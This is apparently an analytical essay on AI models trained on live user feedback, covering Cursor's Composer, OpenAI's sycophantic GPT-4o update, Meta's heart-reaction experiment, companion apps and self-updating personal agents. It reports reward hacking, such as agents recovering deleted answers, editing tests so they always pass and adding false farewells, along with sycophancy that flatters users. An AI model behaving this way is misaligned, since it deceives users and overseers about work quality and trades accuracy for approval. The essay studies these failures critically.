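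Better evidence of understanding would be reasoning that mentions the filter, or an exploit the model used before training had reinforced anything like it. In the interview, Cassano made a claim closer to this, that models sometimes work out that they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks that earn more reward there. He gave no examples or measurements, and he was talking about simulated training, so his remark doesn't settle what Composer knew about live feedback.

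### What real users notice

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, because every part of the system that collects and scores feedback can be exploited. But they argue that real users also make cheating "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want their software to work, and each attempted hack amounts to a bug report that the company can use to improve the training.

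This is right about one important kind of cheating, in which the model looks up an answer it was meant to work out. To create training tasks, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and asks the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes how the model sometimes recovered the answer instead. In one case it decoded a leftover cache file from a Python tool to recover the deleted function's signature, which gives its name, inputs and outputs but not its code. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party interface. Robinson mentions agents that searched a project's version history, or copies of a public test on the internet, for finished solutions. When a real user asks for a new feature, there is usually no deleted answer to find, and if an old version does contain the code, finding it is often good research.

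The argument is weaker for harm that users can't see. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing login test, and the agent changes the test so that it always passes. The programmer sees the test pass and moves on. The edit stays in the codebase, so it scores well on Keep Rate, and the language model that judges satisfaction rates the user as satisfied. This resembles the invented restaurant bookings in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, except that the programmer may not find out for months, and an inexperienced one may never find out. A simulated task could detect the same behavior with tests that the agent can't edit.

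The exploits at Cursor also give little support to the claim. Users whose tasks ended in broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance could not count against the behaviour. Engineers watching the editing rate caught the clarifying questions. Part of Jackson and colleagues' argument also depends on the condition "If our reward truly captures what users want", and reward hacking occurs precisely when that condition fails.

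A company could reduce the blind spot by scoring code again later. Cognition, which makes the coding products Devin and Windsurf, trained a bug-finding model on past changes to open-source projects. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the training data that links a bug fix to the change that introduced the bug. A company could use such links to penalise an agent for edits that someone later had to repair. But it would have to wait weeks or months for some of the scores, and by then the model that wrote the code would be many checkpoints old.

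### What tests before release can catch

The tests in step 4 of Composer's cycle matter because they do not depend on users' approval. Jackson and colleagues name one suite, CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor uses it to measure correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with people. In the third version, a typical task required changes to 181 lines of code, so a model that had stopped editing would fail badly. An agent that rewrites tests to please its user should also fail if the benchmark checks the result independently.

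Other tests cover narrower behaviours, such as following instructions, interpreting ambiguous requests and coping with interruptions. One checks that the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that learned to avoid risky edits could do well on that test, so Cursor also needs tests that catch a model failing to make edits it should make. The engineers also watch for odd habits during simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions a model that started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and one that stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor occasionally adds new rewards to correct such habits.

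Frequent releases can also let small declines add up. Suppose the tests ignore any drop of 0.5% or less from the previous checkpoint. A release every five hours would mean about 34 a week. If each checkpoint were 0.5% worse than the last at some task, all of them would pass, but performance would fall by 16% in a week (0.995³⁴ ≈ 0.84). Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline. Cursor has not said which comparison it makes.

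Blocking a checkpoint that fails a test also doesn't fix the cause, because the next training run uses the same reward and pushes the model in the same direction. Both of Composer's exploits ended only when Cursor changed how it scored the data. The tests still give engineers time to find the cause before the problem reaches users, but only if the tests cover that problem, and standard tests missed the invented bookings.

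### Longer tasks and slower feedback

In March 2026 most of Composer's interactions were short, and feedback usually arrived within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because people would judge finished work instead of a single edit. Cassano also expected the time between model updates to grow, after a period in which Cursor was trying to shorten it.

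With longer tasks, a user who runs the finished program may find a fault that wasn't visible in a single edit, and the longer interval between checkpoints leaves more time for testing. But a user who comes back to thousands of changed lines will probably read a smaller share of them, and may rely on the agent's own summary of what it did.

Feedback would also reinforce actions from earlier in a task. When Composer 2 runs out of space for text during a long task, it writes itself a summary and continues from that. According to the technical report, the final reward then applies to everything the model wrote during the task, including the summaries. Suppose an agent writes a few easy tests in the first hour and reports in the sixth that all tests pass. If the user is pleased, training reinforces the easy tests along with the honest work. With separate feedback on each edit, training would have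 reinforced the weak tests only if the user approved of them. These designs don't credit one task for the user's satisfaction with the next, so the horizon is still a single job, though a job may now last a day.

Cursor has developed one technique that works against this. For Composer 2.5, it added feedback at the point where the model went wrong. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools and calculates what the model would have done after seeing it. An update then moves the model's behaviour without the reminder towards that answer, for that turn only. The correction doesn't depend on how the whole task turned out, so it can discourage a broken tool call even if the final result pleases everyone. Cursor still uses the reward for the complete task as well.

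Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Feedback from a smaller group of users would be more relevant to them, but there would be fewer people to notice a problem, and any weakness they shared in judging code would influence the model more.

Since then Cursor has said little about the five-hour loop. In a mid-2026 talk, Robinson described a less direct route, in which users' ratings, comments and A/B tests help the company decide what to test and which difficult tasks to create, and the model then trains on those tasks. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Grok 4.5, the first model the two companies trained together, learned from trillions of tokens of data on how developers and agents work in Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems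 that take many hours, but does not mention real-time RL. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. It is unclear whether any current model still learns from its users every few hours.

### Other coding products

GitHub and Cognition also use people's behaviour to improve their models, but in the systems they have described, it doesn't directly reward the model in use:

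| Product | What users' behaviour does | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion becomes reward | A new checkpoint every 1.5–2 hours in September 2025 |
| Composer | Reactions to the agent's work become reward | About every five hours in March 2026 |
| GitHub's edit suggestions | Volunteers' editing sessions serve as examples, and live acceptance helps choose releases | Three major updates from April to November 2025 |
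| Cognition's SWE-check | Testers' patience sets a penalty for slowness, and their complaints lead to retraining | Several rounds of training before release |

GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and gives the most promising to a small share of users, whose rates of accepting and hiding suggestions help decide which to release. This process could itself select models based on user feedback, though slowly. Over the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the May model. It was also exploring suggestions that become bolder or more restrained depending on what each developer accepts, dismisses or ignores. If GitHub did this by updating the model's weights, each user's reactions would serve as a live reward signal, but it could instead just adjust a threshold.

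SWE-check, Cognition's bug finder, shows how a company can learn from people's reactions without letting the model influence those reactions during training. Cognition measured how long its employees waited for an early version before switching to something else. Feng and colleagues turned those times into a fixed formula, in which the penalty for a slow answer rises with the share of people who would already have given up. The model was trained on recorded code using this formula, so it could gain by answering faster but couldn't make the testers more patient. When employees complained about false alarms, the team changed the reward to give more weight to whether each reported bug was real, and retrained the model.

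In exchange, Cognition gives up speed and some realism. A formula fitted to a few colleagues may not suit other programmers. Cursor's live loop learns from a much larger group of programmers and can respond to a change in their work the same day. Some open research systems update an agent from the replies of a single user.

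## Chat assistants trained on ratings and engagement

Unlike a programmer, who usually finds out eventually whether a piece of code works, someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job may never learn whether the answer was good. Their rating therefore mostly reflects how the answer felt to read. Companies have trained chat assistants on such ratings anyway, and in the best-known case OpenAI withdrew the resulting model within days.

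### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, mention a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

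OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

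The tax assistant example shows how changes that look harmless can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest "no" about the rent at 1 and a mistaken "yes" at 0.4, while users' ratings average −0.2 and +0.6 as before. If ratings make up 25% of the total reward, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.45. At 50%, the mistaken answer scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.40. Two changes that each shifted 25 points of weight to the ratings would pass when tested separately but reverse the outcome when combined. OpenAI's explanations do not give the real weights.

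They also leave some doubt about how new the practice was. The first says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, while the second describes a signal introduced in the April update. Both can be true if OpenAI had used the clicks differently for earlier models, for instance to choose training examples.

The new signal is a plausible cause of the flattery, but it can't be the only one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the late-March version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. If the April signal was new, something else had already made the model flattering.

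Researchers disagree about where sycophancy starts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues that found it in models with no feedback training, and a later check that did not find it in OpenAI's base models. The paper also cites work that shows mathematically how optimising a learned reward can amplify a bias in people's preferences. Ratings may therefore strengthen a tendency that was already there.

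### How it passed the tests

OpenAI made many slightly different versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

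The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said that it felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few experts, and it relied on the metrics. It later called this the wrong decision.

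The two accounts differ on what the experts said. OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a specific warning before the release as well as a vague one.

HH is a real example of the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied in simulation. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that answers were rewarded in training when the user came back the next day. But OpenAI compared several versions and released the one that brought people back. This kind of selection is weak, but it can favour a general trait, and eagerness to keep talking is a likely one.

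An OpenAI spokesperson defended measuring return visits on the grounds that people return to something useful. But when OpenAI and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but a company that counts return visits would treat both cases as success.

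Users in the A/B test liked the model, but the public complained about it at once. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Another possible explanation is that praise pleases people the first time but annoys them by the twentieth, which ratings of single answers would miss. OpenAI's admission that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time supports this second explanation.

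The company promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on trials, add an optional early testing phase and publicly announce even subtle updates. These measures let people veto a release after the ratings come in, which is the stage where the process had failed.

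OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure it. This would help with praise that users like at first but tire of. However, satisfaction after a month also depends on what the assistant has done to the user during that month. If long-term satisfaction became a reward, training would credit the assistant's actions for effects beyond a single interaction, which is one of the conditions for the classic incentive to tamper with reward.

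User reactions kept influencing the product through managers as well as training. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Devoted users had already saved GPT-4o from retirement once. When OpenAI set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported another backlash, although only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users' attachment can thus keep a model available for longer even if no update rule rewards the model for inspiring it.

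### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show what ratings alone do. In a cleaner comparison at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight one kind of user feedback had in training.

The feedback was the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot add to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers collected a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict from the conversation whether a response would receive one. They used its predictions as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In the A/B test, each version answered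 at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. One user typed gibberish several times and got a cheerful farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Composer drifted towards asking too many questions, so the direction of the drift depends on the details of the reward.

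The farewells were easy to spot but probably explain little of the gain in hearts. From a baseline of about 1,000 hearts per million messages, a 28% rise adds about 280. The share of responses containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points, or 20,800 messages per million. If those messages received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about 21 of the extra 280.

Most of the increase must have come from something else, and Han and colleagues point to a more positive, bubbly tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It is hard to say whether this is reward hacking, because someone who wants company may reasonably like a warmer chatbot, and users gave the hearts sincerely. But the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, so this part of the reward would not stop a warm answer from being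 wrong. It also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, and filtering the training data hardly helped. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but violations still rose slightly.

None of this is reward tampering in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because the assistant did not alter the reward model or change what users wanted. It exploited the correlation between hearts and farewells, and Meta could limit the problem by lowering a weight. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a farewell in the middle of a request would add no reward.

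The paper also proposes using the reward model to screen updates before release. Across ten earlier updates, the model's average score predicted the change in hearts with a correlation of 0.95. The paper suggests combining this score with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone.

A second Meta team, Nie and colleagues, who build the company's social chatbots, trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-ups and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They judged such models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predictor scores long answers higher than questions. Users also tend to give it near the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, and the team compares the effect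 to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The predictor's scores also depended too much on how satisfied the user already was before the response being scored.

The team instead uses two of these predictors to help choose among candidate responses, and the chatbot then learns to imitate the chosen ones. Its main reward comes from trained annotators, who compare how engaging responses are. This reduces the pressure to please users but doesn't eliminate it, because a model that imitates its own best-liked answers still moves towards what users like.

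### Companion apps

Chai Research used engagement as a reward earlier and more openly than the large laboratories. In its 2023 experiments, letting a reward model pick among candidate replies lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Irvine and colleagues also compared three things that the reward model could predict:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users returning after 30 days |
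|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Users responded better when the chatbot avoided replies they disliked, and prolonging conversations was not the best way to bring them back. Explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length. Factors unrelated to the chatbot's writing also affect the engagement measures. For example, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

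These experiments did not update the chatbot's weights. The reward model could only pick from replies the chatbot would already write, so behaviour could not become more extreme from round to round as it did in the experiments on simulated users. Irvine and colleagues planned to remove that limit by alternately retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

Chai Research still presents this work as a commercial success. Its page *Strategic Round II*, with a timeline that runs to February 2026, credits a reward model trained directly on user signals with a huge boost in 30-day retention. Other companion apps disclose less. Nie and colleagues describe the design and methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque, so outsiders can't tell whether these apps train on their users' reactions.

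Return visits are a particularly ambiguous measure for such products because they don't distinguish users who can't do without the app from those who simply enjoy it. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

### Whether people rate flattery higher

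Ratings can teach a model to flatter only if people rate flattery above the alternatives. Across several studies with real participants, whether people did so depended on what the flattering model was compared with.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic responses with non-sycophantic ones. Participants rated the sycophantic ones 9% higher in quality, both in a hypothetical chat and in a live one. Their stated likelihood of using the model again for similar questions was 13% higher. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity.

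People seem to like flattery for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up button doesn't record why the user clicked it, so a developer who treats each click as a vote for good advice will often be wrong.

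A newer study complicates the picture. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. The "objective" assistant was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline got no instructions about personality. They first ran all four on standard tests, where three of them scored as follows:

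| Assistant | Agrees with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four assistants, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But the sycophantic assistants did no better than the baseline.

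Ordinary assistants may already flatter people enough to get most of the available approval, which would reconcile these results. If so, making a typical assistant more sycophantic would raise its ratings only slightly, but training on ratings would work against any attempt to make it more accurate. Ratings also would not give much protection against an assistant becoming more sycophantic. The strongly sycophantic assistant gave up almost every correct answer under pressure, yet its users were about as satisfied as those of the baseline.

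This evidence is limited. Each assistant had only about 50 users per study, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. OpenAI's much larger A/B test found that users preferred HH, though HH also differed from its predecessor in other ways. Flattery also did little harm in these tasks. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with each assistant, and a language model graded their finished emails as similar in quality. The stakes were low too, since a bad email about noisy neighbours does far less damage than bad advice about medication.

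The studies also asked every participant for an opinion, while companies learn only from people who choose to react, and those people may have unusual tastes. Williams and colleagues argue that a small share of users can supply plenty of training examples if a service is big enough, as ChatGPT is. In late 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI could check whether these users give more thumbs-ups than others, or give them to different answers, but outsiders can't.

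### How close the loops are to live

OpenAI trained its April 2025 model on users' ratings of earlier versions, along with other rewards, and staff tested it before release. Until then, users talked to a fixed version, so their ratings affected the model only after a delay. Meta updates its social chatbots in a similar cycle.

Such a loop is slow enough for people to intervene, but time alone does not protect users. In the GPT-4o case, reviewers noticed the problem before release but lacked the authority or evidence to stop the release. A faster loop would have given them less chance to notice the problem, though it might also have replaced the bad version sooner.

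The case is reasonable evidence of feedback gaming. Whether any of it was also tampering depends on whether the people who gave the ratings believed the flattery or merely enjoyed it, and OpenAI has not published data that would show which. Its explanations contain no sign that the model interfered with the collection of ratings, planned across conversations, or understood that ratings would affect its training. However, the company was not testing for such understanding, so the case does not rule it out.

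The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases should not be counted as effects of the April reward signal, because HH was public for only a few days and many of the conversations took place with other versions.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may have a faster loop. Asianet Newsable reported that the beta of Grok 4.20, released in February 2026, would improve itself every week based on what users say, through a "Rapid Learning" design. This press description fits very different arrangements. Engineers might read complaints and rewrite the system prompt. They might add the week's ratings to a training run and test the result, as OpenAI did but about ten times as often. Or software might turn reactions into weight updates with little human review. Only the last two would make users' reactions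 a reward, and xAI may not have disclosed which it uses. The company, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls by its new name, SpaceXAI, now owns Cursor and can draw on Cursor's experience with the five-hour loop. That experience makes a live loop for a chatbot easier to build but isn't evidence that xAI has built one.

Readers can't tell from a privacy policy whether or how a company rewards its models for users' reactions. A company with permission to train on conversations might use them only as examples to imitate, as prompts for practice or as material for safety tests, none of which involves rewarding those reactions. Companies seldom publish all three relevant facts: whether reactions affect the score, which model the score updates and how soon.

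Developers have a commercial reason to shorten the delay between collecting conversations and retraining on them. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In an A/B test, training on the newer prompts led to 10.6% deeper engagement. The conversations supplied only the prompts, while the rewards came from a separate model.

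## Personal agents that retrain on their own user's replies

When a personal agent retrains on its own user's replies, one person supplies most of the feedback. The updated model goes back to that person, whose reactions then drive the next update. Uesato and colleagues' hypothetical personal assistant has this setup. Any benefit from changing the user goes to the agent that caused the change, whereas changing what one person likes has almost no effect on the next version of a chatbot that learns from millions of people.

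### How a reply becomes an update

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, retrain the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that reads files, runs commands and does other jobs on its user's computer. The model runs on a server, and each cycle works like this:

1. The user makes a request, and the model answers or calls a tool.
2. The next message to the server contains the reaction, which is either the user's reply or the tool's result.
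3. A second model, the judge, reads the answer and the reaction and votes +1, −1 or 0.
4. If the reaction shows how the answer should have been different, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences.
5. Once the server has collected 16 samples, a training run updates the weights. The old weights keep answering requests until the new ones are ready.

The judge is instructed to treat it as good when the user says thanks or moves on to the next job, and as bad when the user asks the agent to redo, correct or rephrase something. Unrelated follow-ups score 0. A tool result without an error also earns +1, so an agent could engage in ordinary reward hacking by running needless commands that always succeed.

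Each request gets only one answer, so the system can't compare it with alternatives, and the vote alone decides whether to make that answer more or less likely. A hint gives more detail. Suppose the user tells the tax assistant that it should have opened the rental contract first. The judge turns this into a hint such as "read the contract before answering". The software adds the hint to the original request, calculates how the model's word probabilities would change, and trains the model to behave that way without the hint. Cursor's Composer 2.5 learns from inserted reminders in much the same way. The two parts count equally:

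total loss = loss from the vote + loss from the hint

A vague hint can push the model too far, so the judge writes several hints and the system uses the one that best preserves the model's most likely next words. The system also caps the push on any single word. In a separate experiment on tool use, half of the answers exceeded the length limit by the end of training without this cap, compared with a fifth with it.

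### What the simulated users rewarded

Wang and colleagues tested the system on school maths problems, using a model with four billion parameters. A larger model played three users, each with a preference that the opening message did not reveal. A student disliked answers that looked AI-written, with bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!". Training counted as successful once the model's first answer met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. On average, this took the following number of sessions:

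| Method | Three users share one model | Each user has a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Stored notes (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Retraining was clearly better than storing notes only when the three users shared a model. When each user had a separate agent, which is the arrangement closest to the classic picture, retraining was no faster than storing notes.

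The measure covers style, not accuracy. The researchers told the simulated teaching assistant and teacher to act as if they had not read the homework, so they could not penalise the model for a wrong mark. Before training, the model commented on one correct solution with only "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote several paragraphs of praise with emojis, including "Brilliant work!". The teacher had asked for warmth, and the reward did not depend on whether the student deserved the praise.

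*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about agents that learn on the job, cites the student from the same experiment as an example of training an agent in an environment with poor incentives. The paper's main text does describe a student who wants to avoid appearing to rely on AI, but the instructions in its appendix describe a student who wants to learn the method step by step and must not ask the AI to hide its help. Both students would complain about an overly polished answer, but only the first wants to hide the use of AI.

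Even with the first student, the assistant isn't gaming feedback, because it does what the student wants and the student's approval is sincere. If the student hands in the answer as unaided work, the student misleads the teacher, whose interests don't count when the student rates the answer. Pleasing the user can therefore harm someone else, which is a separate problem with personal agents.

### Learning from the next message without a judge

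The judge is optional. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model act as its own teacher. After the model has answered and the user has replied, the software calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had already read the reply:

signal for a word = log [π(word | conversation, reply) / π(word | conversation)]

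Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words in the answer. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that the answer should have been only YES or NO. The objection makes the extra words less likely. If it lowers a word's probability from 60% to 30%, the signal is log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the update makes the model less likely to use that word. A reply unrelated to the answer barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

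The researchers first trained on 14,000 logged conversations between real people and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. These users were reacting to other models' answers, so their replies were not a live reward for the models being trained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare answers, the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. It also improved slightly on tests of instruction-following, writing, knowledge, and maths and coding. A smaller model improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

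About 6,000 other conversations were unusable because the user never replied. Some of these users were probably satisfied, but others may have given up. A method that learns only from replies cannot distinguish between the two, so it learns nothing from users who were annoyed enough to leave.

The live version used simulated users. For a user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed its behaviour. In another run, they introduced three compatible preferences one after another, and the model kept following the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

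### Training overnight on repaired work

*Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating a personal agent while its user is away. In the first stage, an auxiliary model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, corrects the day's flawed attempts and runs the corrected versions in a fresh copy of the environment to get real tool results. The agent then learns to imitate the versions that pass the checks.

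In the second stage, the agent attempts the tasks again. The auxiliary model finds the first faulty step, replaces it and lets the agent finish the task. It then gives each original and repaired attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and reinforcement learning trains the agent towards the successful attempts.

The researchers built a benchmark in which an agent works for a fictional start-up founder over four days. Its score combines completing the task, avoiding wasted steps and following the founder's preferences. After three nights of training with the new method, a four-billion-parameter agent scored 40.8 out of 100, compared with 21.8 for a reduced version of OpenClaw-RL that learned from votes on tool results and received no hints. The new method scored only 24.3 with its first stage alone and 23.7 with its second alone. It also used 12.3 hours of GPU time per day, a lot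 for one user's assistant.

The founder in Liu and colleagues' benchmark never reacts to the agent's work, although they present the method as learning from users' corrections, among other things. During training, each of his requests states one of his preferences, and the agent learns them from these statements. It still scored 39.3 when the requests gave no hint of his preferences. This suggests that an agent can adapt to a person without being rewarded for that person's approval.

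### Whether corrections weaken the incentive

A vote gives the same credit to any answer that pleases the user, whereas a correction describes a better answer. Suppose the tax assistant falsely adds "I have checked this with the tax office", and its user stops objecting to mistakes. Under OpenClaw-RL, the votes change from −1 to +1, so training reinforces the false assurance. Hints would neither reinforce nor remove it, because the judge writes no hint when the user just says thanks. Learning from hints alone avoids some of the pressure to please, but it took nearly three times as many sessions as the combined method, so developers have a good reason to keep the votes.

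The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues preserves more of the incentive than its lack of a reward model suggests. If the user answers the mistaken advice about rent with "Great, I'll claim it", reading this reply probably makes the model more likely to give the same advice. The signal is then positive, and an answer that wins the user's agreement strengthens itself. The researchers prove a related result. Under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer is

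r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the user's unstated reward for answer y to conversation x, and Z is a normalising term. Training therefore implicitly maximises what the user would reward. The model's own knowledge may provide some protection, because a model that knows tax law might still consider the advice wrong after reading the thanks. A vote of +1 provides no such check. How strong this protection is, and whether it survives repeated updates, remains an open question.

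Sleep-Time Training weakens the incentive to influence the user more than the other two do, because the user's approval is not part of its reward. But the second stage still maximises a score, so the agent could gain by misleading the auxiliary model that assigns the score. The auxiliary model is given a record of what the agent did, which makes it harder to mislead with a false report of success.

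None of the three methods credits an answer for the user's gratitude months later. OpenClaw-RL's personal agents and the self-teaching method credit an answer only for the next reaction, and Sleep-Time Training credits it only for results up to the end of the task. But an answer that changes the user's tastes can still affect later updates.

### The case for agents that never stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that freezing an agent wastes information if it could not find an ideal policy before release but still receives a reward signal afterwards. Such an agent's environment changes because the agent's own actions affect it, conditions shift, people's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. A fixed policy gets worse until someone retrains it, whereas a continual learner can adapt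 as it goes.

Besides Cursor Tab, their main commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 Lyft deployed a system that kept learning how to match drivers with riders, which brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. Lyft first tested the system by alternating between the old and new methods in live use.

Behdin and colleagues respond to safety worries by arguing that fixed policies are not safer, because they either degrade or need human intervention, and both carry risks. They add that continual learning might help a system adapt to new safety rules. They advise developers to monitor performance, drift and safety constraints, and to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner misbehaves.

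This is a good answer to the claim that freezing a model makes it safe forever. A frozen tax assistant will eventually give outdated advice. But a company can teach it new tax law without rewarding it for users' reactions, so the need for updates does not by itself justify such rewards. Behdin and colleagues also limit their argument to reward signals that exist and "can be trusted", and their examples of reliable feedback include click-through and acceptance rates. A personal agent's own actions may make the signal less trustworthy. Behdin and colleagues mention that a recommender can change its users' preferences, but treat this as a reason to keep learning. In the models of Carroll and colleagues, the recommender can also increase its reward by changing those preferences.

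They also want the agent to decide when and how to update, instead of waiting for people to intervene. When Composer started editing less, people at Cursor noticed and corrected its reward. Taking people out of the process could remove that safeguard.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

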